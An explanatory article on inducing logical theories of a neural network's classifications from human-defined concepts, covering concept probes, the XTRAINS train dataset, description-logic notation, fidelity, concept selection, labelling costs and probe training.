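# Inducing logical theories of a neural network's classifications from human-defined concepts

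## What the procedure does and the ideas it needs

Neural networks sort images, sounds and texts into classes, often very accurately, but a person who inspects one finds only numbers. One branch of explainable artificial intelligence tries to describe a trained network with a few logical definitions that people can read. These definitions use everyday concepts and sort inputs the way the network does. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, developed a procedure that finds such definitions automatically and tested it on computer-drawn pictures of trains.

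One picture of this kind shows a locomotive pulling wagons of freight, and a network that recognises "Type B" trains correctly classifies it as Type B. The network's output is a single number, and its last group of layers involves 10,464 further numbers for every picture, none of which has a name. A person asking why the train was classified as Type B would want an answer more like "the train is long, it carries freight, and long freight trains are of Type B". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) obtained that answer for this picture in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, but they had to write the definition of Type B themselves beforehand. The 2022 procedure finds the definition from the network's behaviour.

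### The procedure in one pass

The trained network is the *main network*. Nothing in the procedure alters it. When a picture goes in, each neuron outputs a number, the neuron's *activation* for that picture. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, give the standard formula, which for a neuron *i* comes to

aᵢ = f(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ)

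Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations of the previous layer, the weights w and the bias b are numbers learned in training, and f is a fixed function. A common choice for f replaces negative totals with zero. With that choice, a neuron that receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of 0.5 and −1, with a bias of 0.3, outputs 0.3. A reader can't tell from the value 0.3 whether the picture has a passenger car in it.

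To describe the main network's activations in words, the researchers pick *human-defined concepts*, which are properties that people have named and can label in examples, such as "has a passenger car" or "is a long train". They label a few hundred pictures for each concept, run the pictures through the main network and record the activations. For each concept, they then train a small classifier, called a *mapping network* (elsewhere, a *probe*), to predict the label from the activations. The mapping network receives only the activations, not the picture, so if it reliably predicts "long train", the activations must carry information about the train's length.

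The next step uses a larger batch of pictures, which need no concept labels. For each picture, the mapping networks produce a row of yes-or-no concept values, and the main network produces a classification. Both go to a *logic learner*, a program that searches for logical formulas consistent with positive and negative examples. The positive examples for Type B are the pictures that the main network classified as Type B. They include any that it misclassified, because the aim is to describe the network, including any systematic mistakes it makes.

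The procedure produces an *induced theory*, which defines each output class in terms of the concepts. For the Type B network, the most common result over 20 runs amounted to "long freight trains, and passenger trains that are not empty", according to Fulde (2023), a university seminar review with the same title as the paper it examines, *Looking Inside the Black-Box*.

The basic measure of such a theory is its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the theory and the main network give the same classification:

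fidelity = (inputs that both classify alike) ÷ (inputs tested)

Accuracy is a different quantity, since it compares classifications with the correct labels. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* recounts an influential 1995 proposal by Andrews and colleagues that already treated the two as separate criteria for judging extracted rules. The two can differ in practice. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from networks that recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The trees were respectable predictors of promoters, classifying 87.6% of test cases correctly. But they agreed with the networks on only 85.7%, which means they misdescribed the networks' behaviour in about one case in seven.

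Some authors, such as Trieu and Son, use "fidelity" more loosely and compute it by comparing the accuracy of the extracted rules with the accuracy of the network. This is a weaker test, because two classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs can still disagree on as many as 10%. Ferreira and colleagues' theories classify inputs using concept values that the mapping networks predict, so a low fidelity score may come from a bad definition or from badly predicted concepts.

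### The logical notation

The train theories are written in a *description logic*. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (2019) explains that description logics are all built from individuals, concepts and roles. In the train pictures, an individual is a particular train or wagon. A concept is a class of individuals, such as PassengerCar. A role is a relation between two individuals, and the only one needed here is "has", which links a train to its locomotive and its wagons. Description logics also underlie OWL, the standard language for publishing ontologies on the web.

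| Symbol | Read as | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬ | not | ¬EmptyTrain: anything other than an empty train |
| ⊓ | and | LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain: trains that are both long trains and freight trains |
| ⊔ | or (one or both) | WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain: trains that are war trains, empty trains or both |
| ∃has.X | has some X | ∃has.PassengerCar: trains with at least one passenger car |
| ∀has.X | has only X | ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive): trains with nothing but empty wagons and a locomotive |
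| ≥ 2 has.X | has at least two X | ≥ 2 has.FreightWagon: trains with two or more freight wagons |
| ≡ | is defined as | LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain |
| ⊑ | is a kind of | PassengerCar ⊑ Wagon: every passenger car is a wagon |

The position of the brackets changes a formula's meaning. The formula ∃has.(PassengerCar ⊓ LongWagon) requires a single wagon that is both long and a passenger car. The formula ∃has.PassengerCar ⊓ ∃has.LongWagon also holds for a train with a short passenger car and a long freight wagon.

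"Has only" has a trap of its own. A locomotive running alone satisfies ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive), because it has no wagon that could break the rule. Hence the full definition of an empty train adds a second condition:

EmptyTrain ≡ ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive) ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon

Of the last two symbols in the table, ≡ allows inference in both directions, while ⊑ allows it only from left to right. A long freight train is defined with ≡, so every long freight train is both a long train and a freight train, and every train that is both is a long freight train. The statement (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain means that a train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train, but leaves open whether a train could be a freight train for another reason.

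An *ontology* is a set of logical statements that define the concepts of a domain and relate them to each other. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite separate its general statements, the TBox, from its facts about particular individuals, the ABox. For example, "Every passenger car is a wagon" belongs in the TBox, and "Train i₁ is a long train", written LongTrain(i₁), belongs in the ABox. A mapping network's prediction takes this second form when it is used in logical reasoning.

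### The trains and the three networks

The pictures come from XTRAINS, a dataset of 500,000 synthetic images, each 152 by 152 pixels, that de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite built for research on explanations (*Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset*, 2020). They modelled the trains on an exercise that Larson and Michalski devised in 1977 for programs that learn rules. In the version held by MaRDI, a catalogue of mathematical research data, the learner has to find what distinguishes five eastbound trains from five westbound ones.

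A generator draws each XTRAINS picture by sampling features at random. A train has one to four wagons. About a third of wagons are long (34 pixels rather than 24), and there are six wall shapes and five roof shapes. A wagon may be empty or carry up to three copies of a shape, such as a circle, a triangle or a hexagon. The generator tilts the train by up to 30 degrees either way, thickens some walls, deletes up to a tenth of the train's pixels and puts the result on a random fragment of a photograph. Each picture has 39 yes-or-no labels (such as "has a wagon with two visible wheels"), eight numerical ones, and boxes marking the train and its parts.

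A wagon with at least one circle inside is a passenger car, and a wagon with other shapes inside is a freight wagon. A reinforced car has two walls on each side. The ontology defines the three types using these concepts.

| Type | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A | TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain | A war train has a reinforced car and a passenger car. An empty train has only empty wagons behind the locomotive. |
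| B | TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain | A passenger train has a long passenger car, or at least two passenger cars of any length. A long freight train has at least two freight wagons, and either two long wagons or three wagons in all. |
| C | TypeC ≡ RuralTrain ⊔ MixedTrain | A rural train has an empty wagon, a passenger car or freight wagon, and no long wagon. A mixed train has at least one freight wagon, one passenger car and one empty wagon. |

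A train can belong to more than one type. For example, a train with a long, reinforced passenger car, a freight wagon and an empty wagon belongs to all three. The reinforced passenger car makes it a war train, and so Type A. The same car is long, which makes the train a passenger train, and so Type B. It also has one wagon of each kind, which makes it a mixed train, and so Type C. Because the types overlap, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three separate main networks, each to classify whether or not a train is of one particular type.

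All three are convolutional networks, but their architectures differ. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, apply the same small filters across the whole picture in their early layers. Each network trained on 25,000 images, balanced between trains of its type and other trains, and reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 test images. The 2022 experiments used three networks with the same specification. In training, the networks received only the pictures and the labels for Type A, B or C. They did not receive the ontology or labels for passenger cars or long wagons. Any information about passenger cars in their activations therefore arose as a by-product of learning the types.

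Such artificial data is useful because the rules behind the labels are known. A reader can check whether an induced theory for the Type B network matches the ontology's definition of Type B. For photographs of dogs or tumours, there is usually no such definition.

But a match with the ontology does not prove that the network follows the ontology's rules. The definition of Type C does not mention long trains, but every mixed train has at least three wagons and so counts as long, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite observe that most Type C trains in the data are long. A network could use length as a hint and still score very well.

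Fulde criticizes the dataset more bluntly, calling the accuracies on it unrealistically high. Its relevant features are nearly discrete (a wagon is long or short, a shape is a circle or it isn't), so the classes are rather easy to separate. This criticism seems fair. Experiments on the trains can show that the procedure works in good conditions, but not how much it degrades when the concepts are blurry and the main network is often wrong.

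### Where the idea comes from

People were extracting rules from neural networks long before the term "deep learning" was in use. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, recast the task, previously treated as a search problem, as a learning problem. A trained network can easily supply examples to learn from, since one can feed it any input and record its classification. Their later system TREPAN uses such examples to grow a decision tree. It labels the training examples with the network's own classifications, generates further inputs where there are too few examples to choose a split, and splits the data until each branch contains only, or almost only, one class or the tree reaches a size limit. TREPAN treats the network as a black box, with no access to its neurons, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work equally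 well on other kinds of classifier.

TREPAN's rules test the network's input features, so they are only useful to a reader who understands those features. In one of Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the features were votes in the US Congress, which are easy to understand. But an XTRAINS picture has 23,104 pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel doesn't help a reader understand the network's classification.

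A second tradition extracts rules using the network's internal activations. Trieu and Son call these methods "decompositional" and the black-box methods "pedagogical". They give a small example with a network that computes "exactly one of two inputs is on". The first rule they extract makes the output 0 whenever a certain neuron in the second hidden layer has an activation of at most −0.372. Further rules express that condition in terms of a neuron in the first hidden layer, and then in terms of the inputs. This approach follows the network's structure much more closely than TREPAN does, but the intermediate steps are thresholds on unlabelled neurons.

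De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's 2021 method supplied the missing names. In 2017, Sarker and colleagues had used ontologies to find formulas for a network's classifications, but they used only its inputs and outputs. The 2021 method used mapping networks to extract the concepts from the activations, and an automated reasoner then derived the classification from the ontology. The reasoner could do this only because the ontology already defined Type B.

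In a June 2022 talk, *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues asked on a slide, "What if we do not have the ontology?" The answer was the procedure that Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro, Gonçalves and Leite presented at a conference on knowledge representation that summer. It keeps the mapping networks and replaces the ready-made ontology with a logic learner. According to the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), the ontology-based method presupposes a knowledge base, and the newer procedure weakens that assumption by learning the theory.

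The 2022 procedure draws on both traditions. It looks inside the network for its concepts, then learns the step from concepts to output class as Craven and Shavlik did, by treating the network's classifications as the correct answers. People no longer have to write definitions, but they still have to choose the concepts and label examples of them. Trieu and Son name this labelling as the method's main burden.

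Related work continues, much of it on single neurons. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies DL-Learner, the logic learner that Ferreira and colleagues used, to individual neurons in networks that classify music by genre and instrument. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) takes a similar approach to networks for farm images. In such work, the induced formula describes what makes one neuron respond, whereas Ferreira and colleagues' formulas describe the network's output classes.

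### Theories, single explanations and proofs

"Logical explanation of a neural network" can mean several things, which the literature doesn't always distinguish. Trieu and Son make the usual distinction between local explanations, which account for one prediction, and global explanations, which cover the whole model. The answer about the freight train at the start was local. It used two facts about one picture and the definitions that connect them to Type B. It didn't involve passenger trains, and it doesn't show what the network would reject. An induced theory is global because it has to classify every picture, including the rejected ones. Filling in a theory's concept values for a particular picture gives a local explanation. Deriving a theory from local explanations is much harder, because a set of explanations for accepted trains may not amount to a definition.

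Neither kind is a record of the network's computation. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite present their explanations as plausible accounts of how the network "might have achieved" its results, and Ferreira and colleagues write only that their theories "attempt to represent" the classification process. Fidelity doesn't show that a theory describes the network's computation, because two quite different computations can give the same classifications on every picture in the test set.

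A formal proof about a network provides a guarantee that an induced theory does not. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) encodes the network itself as a logical formula, with every weight and bias as a constraint, and adds the statement that the output is some class other than *c*. A solver then looks for an input within a given range that satisfies the formula. If it proves that none exists, the network must output class *c* for every input in that range, including untested ones. An induced theory rests on a finite sample, so the next picture may contradict it.

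Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha note in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-Based Explainability* that methods that give this guarantee face scalability problems. Their proofs are also about input values, which for a picture means ranges of pixel brightness, so the explanations are again not stated in human-defined concepts. Since the mapping networks are also neural networks, one could give them to the solver too and try to prove a statement about "passenger cars". The proof would then hold for whatever the passenger-car mapping network responds to, and only labelled pictures can show whether that is passenger cars.

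## Choosing the concepts and labelling examples

An induced theory can only contain concepts from a list that someone wrote beforehand. If "has a passenger car" is not on the list, the logic learner cannot use it in a definition, even if the main network's activations clearly encode it. The list is therefore a guess about which properties the main network uses to classify examples.

The easiest place to find candidates is a document that already explains how to tell the classes apart. For German traffic signs, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, translated passages of the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals into description logic. The convention describes signs by their shape, ground colour, border, bar and symbol. Its description of the stop sign with the code B2a became

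B2a ≡ ∃hasShape.Octagon ⊓ ∃hasGround.Red ⊓ ∃hasSymbol.(White ⊓ Stop)

and each part of the formula is a candidate concept. For birds, they used attributes that the makers of a bird dataset had taken from an expert's identification guide. For a network that recognises scenes, they had no such document, so they borrowed ten everyday categories from another dataset, including airplanes, cats and trucks. Someone who knows the domain can also simply propose parts. Fulde gives the example of adding "wheel" for a network that recognises bikes.

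There is no single correct list of concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare the choice to describing a geometric phenomenon in Cartesian or polar coordinates, where the two descriptions differ but both make sense. People can label only the concepts they can define, which is a more serious limit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this kind of probing finds only concepts that researchers were already looking for. If the main network relies on a property that nobody has thought of, the theory can only approximate it with listed concepts that happen to correlate with it.

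### When a concept is relevant

Informally, a concept is relevant to an output class if knowing about the concept can, in some circumstances, settle whether an input belongs to the class. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite made this precise. Let T be the TBox, the general statements of an ontology. Concept C₁ is relevant to concept C₂ if there is some set A of simple facts (or their negations) such that, for an individual x:

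1. C₂(x) does not follow from T and A.
2. C₂(x) does follow from T, A and C₁(x).
3. T, A and C₁(x) do not contradict each other.

For example, "long train" (C₁) is relevant to Type B (C₂), which can be shown with an A that contains only FreightTrain(x). Condition 1 holds because a freight train with two short wagons is not of Type B. Condition 2 holds because adding LongTrain(x) makes x a long freight train, and all long freight trains are of Type B. Condition 3 holds because long freight trains can exist. "Passenger train" is also relevant, and here A can be empty because being a passenger train is enough for Type B.

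Every concept would be relevant to everything without conditions 1 and 3. Without condition 1, A could contain TypeB(x) itself, and Type B would then follow after adding any fact, such as one about the roof. Without condition 3, A could contain ¬C₁(x), and adding C₁(x) would then produce a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic. With both conditions in place, "has an open-roof car" is not relevant to any of the three train types, whose definitions do not involve roofs.

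The formal definition of relevance needs an ontology, but the 2022 procedure is meant for cases where nobody has one, so only the informal definition is available there. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues applied the formal definition to the trains and traffic signs datasets and relied on judgement for the others. Relevance also depends on human definitions, so it doesn't guarantee that the main network uses the concept. Experiments are needed to show whether networks tend to represent the relevant concepts.

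### Eleven concepts and three networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran that experiment in 2021. They chose 11 concepts from the train ontology and tried to read each one from each of the three main networks, including those to which it was not relevant. Each mapping network had 800 labelled pictures for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The sets were balanced, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different pictures and averaged the results.

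The relevant concepts usually came out with the highest accuracy, and the lowest accuracies belonged to concepts that were not relevant. "Has a reinforced car", for instance, was easier to read from the Type A network, whose task depends on it, than from the other two. "Has an open-roof car" was not readable from any of them. The four relevant concepts that did best on each network reached the following accuracies when the mapping networks received all the activations from the network's last group of layers:

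| Main network | Relevant concepts and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Type A | has a reinforced car 99.5%, empty train 99.4%, war train 97.2%, has a freight wagon 93.7% |
| Type B | has a freight wagon 96.8%, long train 96.7%, freight train 95.2%, passenger train 94.9% |
| Type C | rural train 98.2%, has a long wagon 98.1%, mixed train 94.8%, has a freight wagon 94.6% |

(Freight wagons presumably matter to Type A because a train with a freight wagon can't be an empty train.)

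There were two kinds of exception, both useful to someone drawing up a list of concepts. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to Type B, since a long passenger car makes a train a passenger train, but it was harder to read from the Type B network than its relevance would suggest. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy, since a network that already represents "long train" and "passenger train" can decide on Type B without separately recording whether any wagon is long. A low score for a relevant concept may therefore mean that the network represents the same information in another way.

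The opposite case was "long train", which is not relevant to Type C but was readable from the Type C network because its training data was biased towards long trains. This exception seems to me the more important one for anyone looking for faults in a network, because a list confined to relevant concepts could never produce a theory that mentions train length, even if the network relied on it heavily. The list should therefore also include suspected shortcuts, meaning properties that ought not to matter but often accompany the class in the training data.

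### What a poor list does to the theory

In 2022 Ferreira and colleagues tested what happens when the list lacks the concepts that a definition needs. According to Fulde, the test was meant to rule out that the earlier fidelity scores came from chance correlations in the data. High fidelity would mean very little if five random concepts did as well as the standard list of 11 chosen ones. Ferreira and colleagues drew 20 random sets of five concepts, trained mapping networks for each set and induced theories as usual. The average fidelity was 72.6%, according to Leite and colleagues. With the standard list it had been about 99%.

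Leite and colleagues show the result for one of the sets, whose five concepts were "long freight train", "has a long wagon", "has a passenger car", "has at least two passenger cars" and "has at least three wagons".

| Type | Induced definition | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| A | always true | 50.16% |
| B | has at least three wagons, or is a long freight train | 92.53% |
| C | has at least three wagons and a passenger car, or has neither two passenger cars nor a long wagon | 76.78% |

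The theory for Type A puts every train into the class. It agrees with the main network exactly when the network classifies a picture as Type A, so the 50.16% agreement is the share of test pictures that the network accepted. A user who sees a theory like this can tell that the logic learner found nothing in the available concepts worth putting in a definition. In this case, that is fairly clearly because Type A depends on reinforced cars and on trains with only empty wagons, and the list of concepts covered neither.

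The concepts may still carry information despite a collapse. A long freight train without a passenger car can be neither a war train nor an empty train, so a definition that excluded such trains would have beaten 50%. The learner may have missed this definition because it is biased towards short formulas, or because the necessary concepts were not available to it. Fulde reports that Ferreira and colleagues dropped any concept whose mapping network was less than 90% accurate, and several of these five concepts are not relevant to Type A, so they were probably hard to extract from the network. Before adding concepts to the list, a user should check how many of the existing ones met that threshold.

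The Type B result worries me more than the collapse to "always true", which is obviously not an explanation. The Type B definition is much easier to believe because it is short, sounds reasonable and agrees with the network on 92.53% of the pictures. But it uses other concepts as stand-ins for passengers, which it doesn't mention. A train of three empty wagons fits the definition but is not of Type B, and a train with a single long passenger car is of Type B but doesn't fit.

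Including too many concepts does far less harm than including too few. Fulde notes that the learned definitions in the standard experiment used only about three of the 11 concepts on average. A generous list therefore seems the right policy, although someone has to label examples for every concept on it. The level of detail is a separate choice, since one can describe the same network with concepts about whole trains or about single wagons.

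### Who labels, and what a label means

Fulde describes the labelling as work for domain experts. Nobody had to label anything in the original experiments, because the program that drew the trains also recorded what it had drawn. For their 2025 traffic-sign work, however, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues labelled 200 training pictures and 60 test pictures of each of 43 signs for 41 concepts by hand. That comes to about 458,000 yes-or-no values, though the type of sign must often have made the answer obvious.

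The labelled examples also define each concept for the mapping network, which never receives a written definition, so the people who label them need a rule for doubtful cases. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled part of the bird dataset, they marked an attribute as present only if it was visible in the picture. Under this rule, a bird of a yellow-bellied species photographed from behind is labelled as having no yellow belly. An ornithologist could defend the opposite rule just as easily, but it would train the mapping network to predict the species rather than what the picture shows.

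The choice of pictures also matters. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) applied a method that names single neurons after concepts twice, using a different labelled photo collection each time. Of 123 strongly responding neurons, 69 received very different names in the two runs. Only seven of those 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so neurons that respond to two concepts explain little of the disagreement.

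Researchers usually balance the examples, using as many pictures that show the concept as pictures that don't. Otherwise, a classifier can score well without learning the concept. In the bird data, only 289 of the 11,788 pictures carry the label "needle-shaped bill", so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 97.5% of the time. But balancing leaves few examples for rare concepts. After relabelling, only 190 pictures with a needle-shaped bill remained, so a balanced set can have at most 380 pictures for training and testing together.

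### How many labels, and how good

In 2021, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared mapping networks trained on the main network's activations with ordinary convolutional networks trained directly on the pictures. They used the 12 concepts in the table of accuracies above, gave both kinds of network the same number of labels, and chose the best of 22 designs for the convolutional networks. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially when labels were few. They start from activations in which the main network has already extracted much of the information needed to recognise a concept such as "passenger car".

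Whether this carries over to real photographs was an open question until the 2025 study by de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues. They probed eight networks trained on six datasets:

| Dataset | Task of the main network | Its accuracy | Its parameters | Some of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 84.2% | 85.8 million | furry, striped, wooden |
| DeepFashion | 12 kinds of clothing | 59.6% | 44.5 million | hooded, strapless |
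| Places365 | 365 kinds of scene | 54.7% | 28.4 million | airplane, cat, truck |
| CUB | 200 bird species | 85.8% | 28.4 million | yellow belly, needle-shaped bill |
| GTSRB | 43 traffic signs | about 98% | 2.3 million | circular, red ground |
| XTRAINS | three train types, one network each | about 99% | 0.4 to 0.6 million | long train, war train |

For each dataset they picked 10 or 11 concepts and trained five kinds of probe, from simple linear classifiers to the mapping networks of 2021. They averaged every result over five repetitions. Except when varying the amount of data, they used 500 labelled examples per concept, or as close to that as the data allowed.

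For relevant concepts, the probes' accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 examples. With 250 examples, or about 0.8% of the main network's training data, they reached on average 97.3% of the best accuracy measured. Probes for irrelevant concepts needed more examples and were still clearly less accurate. This repeats the 2021 pattern on a wider range of networks.

The 97.3% is a share of the best accuracy, not an accuracy itself. If a concept's best accuracy is 80%, 97.3% of that is about 78%, so the concept would fail the 90% cut-off with either 250 or 1,000 labels. This matters for the theory because, as Fulde reports, when Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of training examples between 50 and 1,200, the mapping networks' accuracy and the resulting theories' fidelity rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.82). The 2025 study trained probes but induced no theories,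 so it doesn't show how well theory induction works on bird photographs. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) derives minimum training-set sizes from learning theory, which can help a user work out in advance how many examples to label.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether a larger main network requires more labelling, since its probes have more activations to take as input. They retrained the train and traffic-sign networks at different sizes and kept only versions within 1.5% of the original's test accuracy. Probe accuracy was slightly higher for the largest versions, by 1.8% on average. Shrinking the networks had a larger effect and reduced probe accuracy, especially for the small train networks, where it fell by 3.9%.

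In the same two settings, they tested whether the labelled pictures have to be new to the main network. Researchers usually avoid its training pictures, in case it responds differently to them. They found no statistically significant effect, even when every picture came from the training set. Reusing training pictures saves a good deal of effort where pictures are scarce, as long as the probes are still tested on fresh ones.

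Wrong labels do more harm. Flipping a random 20% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms, and the loss grew much larger beyond 30%. Real mistakes were more harmful than random ones. In the bird dataset, 18.2% of the checked labels were wrong, slightly fewer than in the random test, but training on the original labels lowered accuracy by 13.1%. This is probably because more than nine in ten of the real errors marked an attribute as present when it was absent. Of the 271 pictures labelled as showing a blue belly, 130 did not. A probe can average out scattered mistakes, but when almost half the positive examples are wrong in the same way, it partly learns a different concept.

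### Can labelling keep up with large models?

Fulde's main objection to the procedure concerns scale. Advanced models recognise thousands or millions of concepts, including some that were never labelled in their training data. To Fulde, it seems "hopeless" to find suitable concepts to explain all of these and label examples of each by hand. Unless the labelling can be automated, Fulde expects the procedure to stay limited to narrow settings, such as particular cases of medical diagnosis or specialised manufacturing.

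I think the objection is overstated for classifiers with a fixed list of outputs. Classes can share concepts, and the traffic-sign study labelled 41 concepts for 43 signs. At one concept per class and 250 labels per concept, a network with 1,000 classes would need 250,000 labels, which is a lot of work but possible. The objection is stronger for large language models, which have no fixed list of classes to explain, and for tasks where only a specialist can label the examples, because 250 labels from a radiologist are expensive.

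One option is to have another model label the examples. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tested this with vision-language models, which connect images with written descriptions. Its setting was slightly different, since its networks were trained from the start to classify using concepts, but the labelling task is the same. The study compared the models' labels with expert labels by precision (the share of a model's "present" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of examples where the concept is present that the model labels "present").

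| Dataset | Concepts | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 112 | Grounding DINO | above 90% | above 90% |
| CUB (birds) | 112 | LLaVa | above 92% | about 66% |
| CelebA (faces) | 39 | LLaVa, the best | above 67% | above 67% |
| Shapes3d (simple rendered objects) | 42 | CLIP, the best | barely above 30% | barely above 30% |

Suppose half of a training set consists of pictures that the model labelled "present". At 67% precision, about one label in six is then wrong, not counting the cases that the model missed. That is close to the error rate of the original bird labels, so the labels are usable but make the results worse. At 30% precision, more than a third of the labels are wrong, which is past the point where probes become much less accurate. The worst results came from simple artificial pictures, although the induction procedure has done best on pictures of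 that kind. The study suggests that the models do better on concepts whose descriptions appeared in their training data, such as hair colour or eyeglasses.

These were fairly small models, chosen partly because larger ones cost more to run, so automatic labelling may be able to do better than these figures. Its quality still varied enormously between domains, so a user would have to check a hand-labelled sample for each new one. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) takes a related approach, using a small number of human annotations to refine concept models built with guidance from a vision-language model.

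Researchers can also generate text examples. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues did this in *What are They Thinking?* (2026) for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They began with 30,000 short passages from old books, which served as templates for sentence structure. For each template, a language model wrote one new passage with the concept and one without it. In a pair for "ambition", Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah only wants the followers to see something. Because both passages follow the same template, a probe can't tell them apart by sentence structure alone.

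The generating model did not always produce what the prompt requested, so Abdelwahab and colleagues relabelled every passage using a language model as a classifier. They revised the classifier's instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 passages. They kept only the pairs in which it found the concept in exactly one passage. This left between 8,296 (investigation) and 15,350 (envy) examples for each concept. Anyone can reuse these examples with any language model, but must record the activations again for each model.

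The human effort per concept has not shrunk, however. The 360 hand-labelled passages are more than the 250 examples that were nearly enough in the 2025 image study. But the result is a much larger dataset, with controlled pairs, that nobody has to label again for the next model. Up to a tenth of the labels may still be wrong, and a language model's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it tends to label any mention of a goal as ambition, the probe will learn to do the same, and "ambition" will mean something broader in a theory built on the probe.

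## Training classifiers that read concepts from activations

Once the pictures for a concept have labels, training its mapping network takes little time. Each mapping network predicts one concept, so every main network needs 11 of them to cover the standard list of 11 concepts. The training is ordinary machine learning, but it is difficult to choose which activations to use as input and how powerful a classifier to allow. A very powerful classifier could learn to recognise passenger cars even if the main network had not learned to.

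### From a picture to a yes or no

Fulde sets out the computation in formulas. Suppose the main network has layers L₁ to L_d. Running a picture through it produces an array of activations for each layer, O₁ to O_d. Together these are usually far too many for a small classifier, so each layer also has a mask, S₁ to S_d. A mask has the same shape as the layer's activations, with a 1 for every activation to keep and a 0 for every one to discard. Multiplying masks and activations position by position (written ⊙) and lining up the results in one long row (written vec) gives the input of the mapping network:

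v = vec(S₁ ⊙ O₁, …, S_d ⊙ O_d)

As written, the formula leaves the discarded activations in the row as zeros, but the software removes them, so v contains only the k activations that the masks keep.

The simplest mapping network is a single neuron. Like any other neuron, it adds a bias b to the weighted sum of its inputs. The sigmoid function σ then squeezes the total, z, into the range from 0 to 1:

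σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An output above 0.5 counts as "concept present", and an output below 0.5 as "absent".

For example, if a layer has the four activations 0.3, 0, 2.1 and 0.8, and the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0, the input v is (0.3, 2.1). If the "passenger car" neuron has weights of −1 and 2 and a bias of −3, z is 0.9 and σ(z) is 0.71, so the neuron predicts that the picture has a passenger car.

Training finds the weights and the bias. Let p be the output for a labelled picture, and let t be 1 if the label is "present" and 0 if it is "absent". The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the average of a quantity known as the binary cross-entropy:

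loss = −[t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)]

An output of 0.71 gives a loss of 0.34 if the picture has a passenger car and 1.24 if it doesn't. The loss grows without limit as a wrong output approaches certainty, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The main network has to process each picture only once, because its recorded activations can be reused for every concept on the list.

In 2021 de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained on 800 pictures with Adam, a standard optimisation method, and stopped when the result on the 200 validation pictures had not improved for 15 passes through the data (the "patience"). According to Fulde, the patience was 20 in 2022. Early stopping matters because the inputs far outnumber the examples. A single neuron that takes in all 10,464 activations from the last group of layers in the Type B network has 10,465 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any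 labelling of 800 pictures, even a random one. Its accuracy therefore has to be judged on the 1,000 test pictures, not the training pictures.

### One neuron or a small network

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried two classifier designs, a single neuron and a network with three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. For the Type B network, the three-layer classifier has about 105,000 parameters, roughly a quarter as many as the Type B network has.

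A single neuron can detect a concept that joins other recorded properties with "and" or "or". Suppose one activation is 1 if the train has a reinforced car and 0 otherwise, and a second activation does the same for passenger cars. A train with both is a war train. The neuron can detect this by adding the two activations and subtracting 1.5, which gives a positive total only if both are 1.

But no weights work for "exactly one of the two". The totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both have to be positive, so their sum would be positive. The totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would both have to be negative, so their sum would be negative. But both sums equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. A network with a hidden layer can compute "exactly one" by using one hidden neuron to detect "at least one" and another to detect "both". The output neuron then subtracts the second from the first.

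De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite thought that linear classifiers, including single neurons, were generally insufficient for the concepts in an ontology. Later work on the same trains casts some doubt on this. Fulde reports that the mapping networks of 2022 had only an input and an output layer, yet theories induced from their outputs had a fidelity of about 99%. Linear classifiers therefore seem able to read most of the useful concepts, at least on the trains.

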